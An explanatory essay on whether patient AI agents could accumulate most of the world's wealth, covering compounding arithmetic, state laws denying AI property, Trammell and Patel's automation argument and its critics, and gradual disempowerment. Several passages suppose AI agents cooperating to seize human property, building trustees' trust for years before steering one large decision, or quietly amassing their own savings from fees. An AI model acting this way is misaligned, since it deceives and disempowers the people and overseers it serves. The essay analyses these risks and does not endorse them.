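If r is constant, her wealth grows at the same rate as her spending. If θ is 1, as in the earlier two-period savings example, she spends a share ρ of her wealth every year. A saver with a discount rate of 4% therefore spends 4% of her wealth, and one with a rate of 1% spends 1%. If both earn 5%, the first saver's wealth grows by 1% a year and the second's by 4%.

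The return determines whether the less patient saver gets richer or poorer, but not how quickly she falls behind. The gap between the two savers' growth rates is the difference in their discount rates divided by θ. If the return fell to 2%, the patient saver's wealth would grow by 1% a year and the other's would shrink by 2%, so the gap would still be 3 percentage points.

Now suppose that AI agents with a discount rate of 1% start with 1% of all wealth, and people with a rate of 4% own the rest. The ratio of the agents' wealth to the people's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 3% a year, so the agents will own half of everything after

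ln(99)/0.03 ≈ 153 years

If θ were 2, it would take 306 years. The table shows what happens when θ is 1 and the agents are also better investors.

| Agents' advantage | Share after 10 years | Share after 30 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points of extra return | 1.2% | 1.8% | 230 |
| 3 points of patience | 1.3% | 2.4% | 153 |
| 3 points of patience and 2 of return | 1.6% | 4.3% | 92 |
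| 10 points of extra return | 2.7% | 17% | 46 |
| 3 points of patience and 10 of return | 3.6% | 33% | 35 |

An advantage of two percentage points in returns seems possible, since American fund investors lost more than that through bad timing. A ten-point advantage would require something rarer, such as early access to the fastest-growing private companies. It would also be hard to sustain, because trading profits come largely from other investors' mistakes, and those investors would have less and less money to lose. But if agents did have a ten-point advantage, over a few decades it would matter far more than patience.

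The risk of losing everything slows the growth of the agents' wealth in two ways. If each agent has a yearly chance h of losing its savings, it will discount at 1% plus h and so spend more, and a share h of the agents' combined savings will also disappear every year. Their combined wealth will therefore grow at r − 1% − 2h. If h is 1.5%, it will grow no faster than the wealth of people whose savings are safe. If h is 0.3%, roughly the risk of seizure that old English endowments seem to have faced, the 153 years become 191.

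### What an agent would need, and what the law allows

This arithmetic assumes that agents own their savings or control them as an owner would, that they keep the returns, that their savings are safe from seizure, and that they want to keep accumulating. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A trading program may control $10 million but pass its profits to a bank every evening. An agent that manages a room's heating may securely own $500 and not want more.

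Several American states have barred AI from owning property by denying that it can be a legal person. Idaho passed the first such law in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that North Dakota and Utah followed, and that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In April 2026 Tennessee specified that "person" in its laws does not include artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

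A more explicit bill in Ohio would prohibit AI systems from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Regulatory Review criticises such laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering them as AI changes. A legislature can still repeal them, so they are weak evidence about who will own property in 153 years.

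Argentina has considered moving the other way. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill to create "non-human corporations" run by AI. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, several legal experts thought Argentina would be the first country to create such a legal category, but every company would need a human administrator to oversee it. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that each company would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability, who would have to pay its debts if it couldn't. The proposal was still a bill in early October, when Abel (2026) suggested in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* that it owed more to some rich people's and politicians' fascination with technology than to a real business opportunity.

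Under these rules, an agent may run a company but somebody else owns it. An agent could still control money without legally owning it, for example by holding the only password to a cryptocurrency account. But it couldn't ask a court to return the money if someone took it, so its hazard rate would probably be well above the 1.5% that cancels a three-point advantage in patience.

### The prediction that the most patient will own nearly everything

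The best-known recent argument that patience will determine who owns the world's wealth is about people rather than AI agents. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because workers can use only so many hammers. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which kept inequality from spiralling.

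This correction would stop working once robots could use the hammers. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and those who saved more of it would own a growing share of the wealth. Trammell and Patel expect that, without large-scale redistribution, almost everything would end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or their heirs. Within that group, it would go to those who save the most and invest for the longest term.

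They also expect some of the checks on great fortunes to weaken. Heirs have often wasted what they inherited, but a family could prevent this with a trust that its descendants can't spend quickly. An AI agent may also be easier to commit to a policy than a person is. Investment skill would eventually matter less, because everyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice. Large investors might still earn more, partly because they have better access to private companies. In the United States, these companies' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

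Attitudes to risk would still matter. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or halve in a year, so that its average return is 25%. An investor who puts in everything each year will typically end up with about what she started with, because one doubling and one halving cancel out. If she puts in half each year and keeps the rest in cash, her wealth is multiplied by 1.5 in a good year and 0.75 in a bad one, so $100 becomes $112.50 after one of each. This is about 6% growth a year, twice the gap produced by a three-point difference in patience. The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to invest that maximises this kind of growth. Trammell and Patel argue that if people save at the same rate and have the same opportunities, those who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

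To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a high and progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. They also mention a minimum rate of spending. In the example with θ equal to 1, a 4% minimum would remove the agents' entire advantage from patience, because they would have to spend as large a share of their wealth as people do. American foundations already have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that requirement would hardly slow the growth of their wealth if investments earned several times that rate.

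### Whether property and wages would survive

In this prediction, AI systems do the investing while people remain the owners. Ben Thompson doubts this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd to suppose that AI could become so capable yet stay under human control and the property laws of 2025. He thinks people would more realistically lose control of it. If they kept control, he expects abundance to change how people think about property.

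Zvi makes a similar objection in *Dos Capital*. He agrees that the conclusion follows if people remain the main owners and governments respect property without limit, but he sees no reason to expect either. He thinks that if the law allowed AIs to own capital, they would end up with all of it, because the highest returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them. If it didn't, AIs would have trouble making the transactions the economy depended on.

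Guive Assadi's reply, according to Zvi, is that giving AIs property rights would give them a stake in the legal system. An agent with savings in a bank has a reason to want courts that protect deposits, including those of the bank's human customers. Zvi answers that AIs might cooperate to seize human property while respecting each other's, as groups of people have often done to rich but powerless minorities. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest if courts can't easily take human property without making AI property less safe too.

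The objection about property is more serious for patience than for skill. An agent that is only more patient needs the law to protect its savings for 153 years, during what might be the largest economic change in history, compared with 35 years for an agent that also has a ten-point advantage in returns. English monasteries lost their land after holding it for centuries under much steadier conditions.

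In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht questions whether capital would take nearly all income. He argues that this would require either that people become useless at every task or that capital grow without limit. For unlimited growth, the return on one more machine must always exceed depreciation plus the return that savers require for waiting, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this condition harder to meet because it makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers require 3%, the return must exceed 33%. More patient savers who require only 1% would still need a return above 31%.

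If returns eventually fell below the hurdle, capital might receive 70% or 80% of income and workers the rest. Patient agents could still end up owning nearly all the capital, but people would earn the workers' share in wages. Albrecht's basic model gives every saver the same patience. If some savers are more patient than others, they will keep accumulating after the others have stopped, until the return falls to their own discount rate. At that return, the less patient savers are running down their wealth.

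Thompson also expects people to keep earning because other people will want human art, company and conversation, even if machines can supply something similar. In notes added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that full automation in their sense requires only that capital is abundant and that machines can make everything people value, or a close substitute, so people could still work and earn high wages. The disagreement is then about how much people will pay for the human version. If they spend half their income on it, wages will remain a large share of the economy.

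Albrecht objects that workers would pay for the proposed tax. Suppose savers insist on a return of 3% after tax. If the government takes half of the return, they will finance only investments that earn at least 6%. Businesses will have fewer machines per worker, so wages will be lower. An international agreement would stop savers from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of saving it. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth, but think the tax is worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

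### How wealth could pass from people to AI agents

Even if people begin by owning everything, they may not keep it. The blogger Beren argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people could lose out as Europe's landowning aristocrats did, who had most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began. The fastest growth came from factories and railways, and industrialists who understood these could build a huge business from a small loan. Landowners knew a lot about farming but couldn't tell what a site was worth to a factory owner, so they charged too little for it.

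Beren thinks AI agents would have the same kind of advantage. They would know more than their human investors about new industries, and they would keep some of the value they created there. People couldn't protect themselves by buying index funds, because these mostly hold established companies and much of the growth would come from new ones.

Small losses would add up. If 1% of people's share of wealth passed to AI agents in every round of investment and none came back, people would have half of their original share left after 69 rounds. Beren believes the real losses would be much larger, since established owners have probably captured less than half of the value in past economic changes. But some wealth would flow back, because agents would have to pay for land, electricity and perhaps taxes. If 3% of the agents' share returned to people in each round, people's share would settle at three-quarters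 of all wealth.

A reader of the post replied that people would keep most of the capital if they could reliably give AI agents the goals they intended, because the agents would then use their knowledge to benefit their owners. This would be like an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats' factory managers and workers were devoted to making the aristocrats richer. Another reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others objected that this overlooks the noble families that lost everything.

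Beren expects people to live better than they do now even as their share shrinks. To keep it from shrinking, he proposes that only people pursue long-term plans of their own, while AI agents stick to short tasks or strictly follow human instructions. He sees little economic reason to build agents that act independently over long periods. One reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can work towards a distant goal is worth more than one who can't.

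### Influence without ownership

An agent can affect how people use their money without owning anything itself. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect competition to push companies into letting AI systems choose investments, suppliers and staff. A company that insisted on close human oversight would be slower and might lose its customers. People might remain rich, perhaps as owners of capital, while making fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it could happen even if no AI system sought power.

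Suppose a pension fund has ten human trustees and an agent that prepares every investment proposal. The trustees can reject any proposal, but they see only the ones the agent sends them. If each trustee has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, about two of the original ten will remain after a decade. By then, the agent's files may contain the only full account of why the fund owns what it does. New trustees who want to change the investment strategy would then have to ask the agent to explain the current one.

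At present, though, the trustees would probably outlast the model, because developers replace commercial models quickly. The files would remain, and whoever could read them would gain the influence. A new trustee or a competitor's model could read them if the agent had kept them in plain language. But if only one company's models could understand them, the fund would find it hard to change supplier, and the influence would pass to that company.

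Patience would help an agent that wanted influence for its own purposes. It could give the trustees excellent advice for years and then use their trust to steer one large decision. This strategy makes sense only if the agent, or a successor with the same goal, is likely to last long enough to carry it out. The same condition applies to Yampolskiy's AI that waits decades to strike.

Agents could also gain influence over governments. Trammell and Patel argue that people could keep some political power after their work lost its economic value, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit replies that biological weapons mainly threaten people, and would threaten a state less as it relied more on machines. He adds that governments have depended on human officials and soldiers, whom AI could replace at about the same time as other workers.

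### Saving for a principal and saving for itself

An agent that saves for its principal may choose the same investments as one that saves for itself, but the principal can spend the money. The agent's success therefore makes her richer and widens the gap between her and people without such an agent. Suppose two sisters each inherit $100,000 and earn the same return. One lets her agent limit her spending to 1% of her wealth a year, and the other spends 4%. After 30 years, the first will have about two and a half times as much as the second, and she will be free to dismiss the agent and spend it all.

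A charitable trust falls between these cases when its founder has died. Nobody can spend the money on themselves, and a patient agent advising the trustees might recommend spending as little as the law allows. Trammell and Patel expect trusts and foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. The agent wouldn't own this wealth, but no living founder could tell it that it had saved enough.

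An agent could also start by saving for its principal and gradually build up its own savings. Suppose it manages $1 million that earns 5% a year, and each year its principal spends 4% of her wealth and pays a 0.5% fee. If the agent could keep the fee, invest it at the same return and spend only 1% of its own savings a year on computing power, it would be as rich as she was after about 59 years, when each would have roughly $1.35 million. If it spent 4%, as she does, catching up would take about 139 years. Today the fee goes to the company that supplies the agent, so that company's shareholders would catch up with her in 59 years only if they were as patient as the agent.
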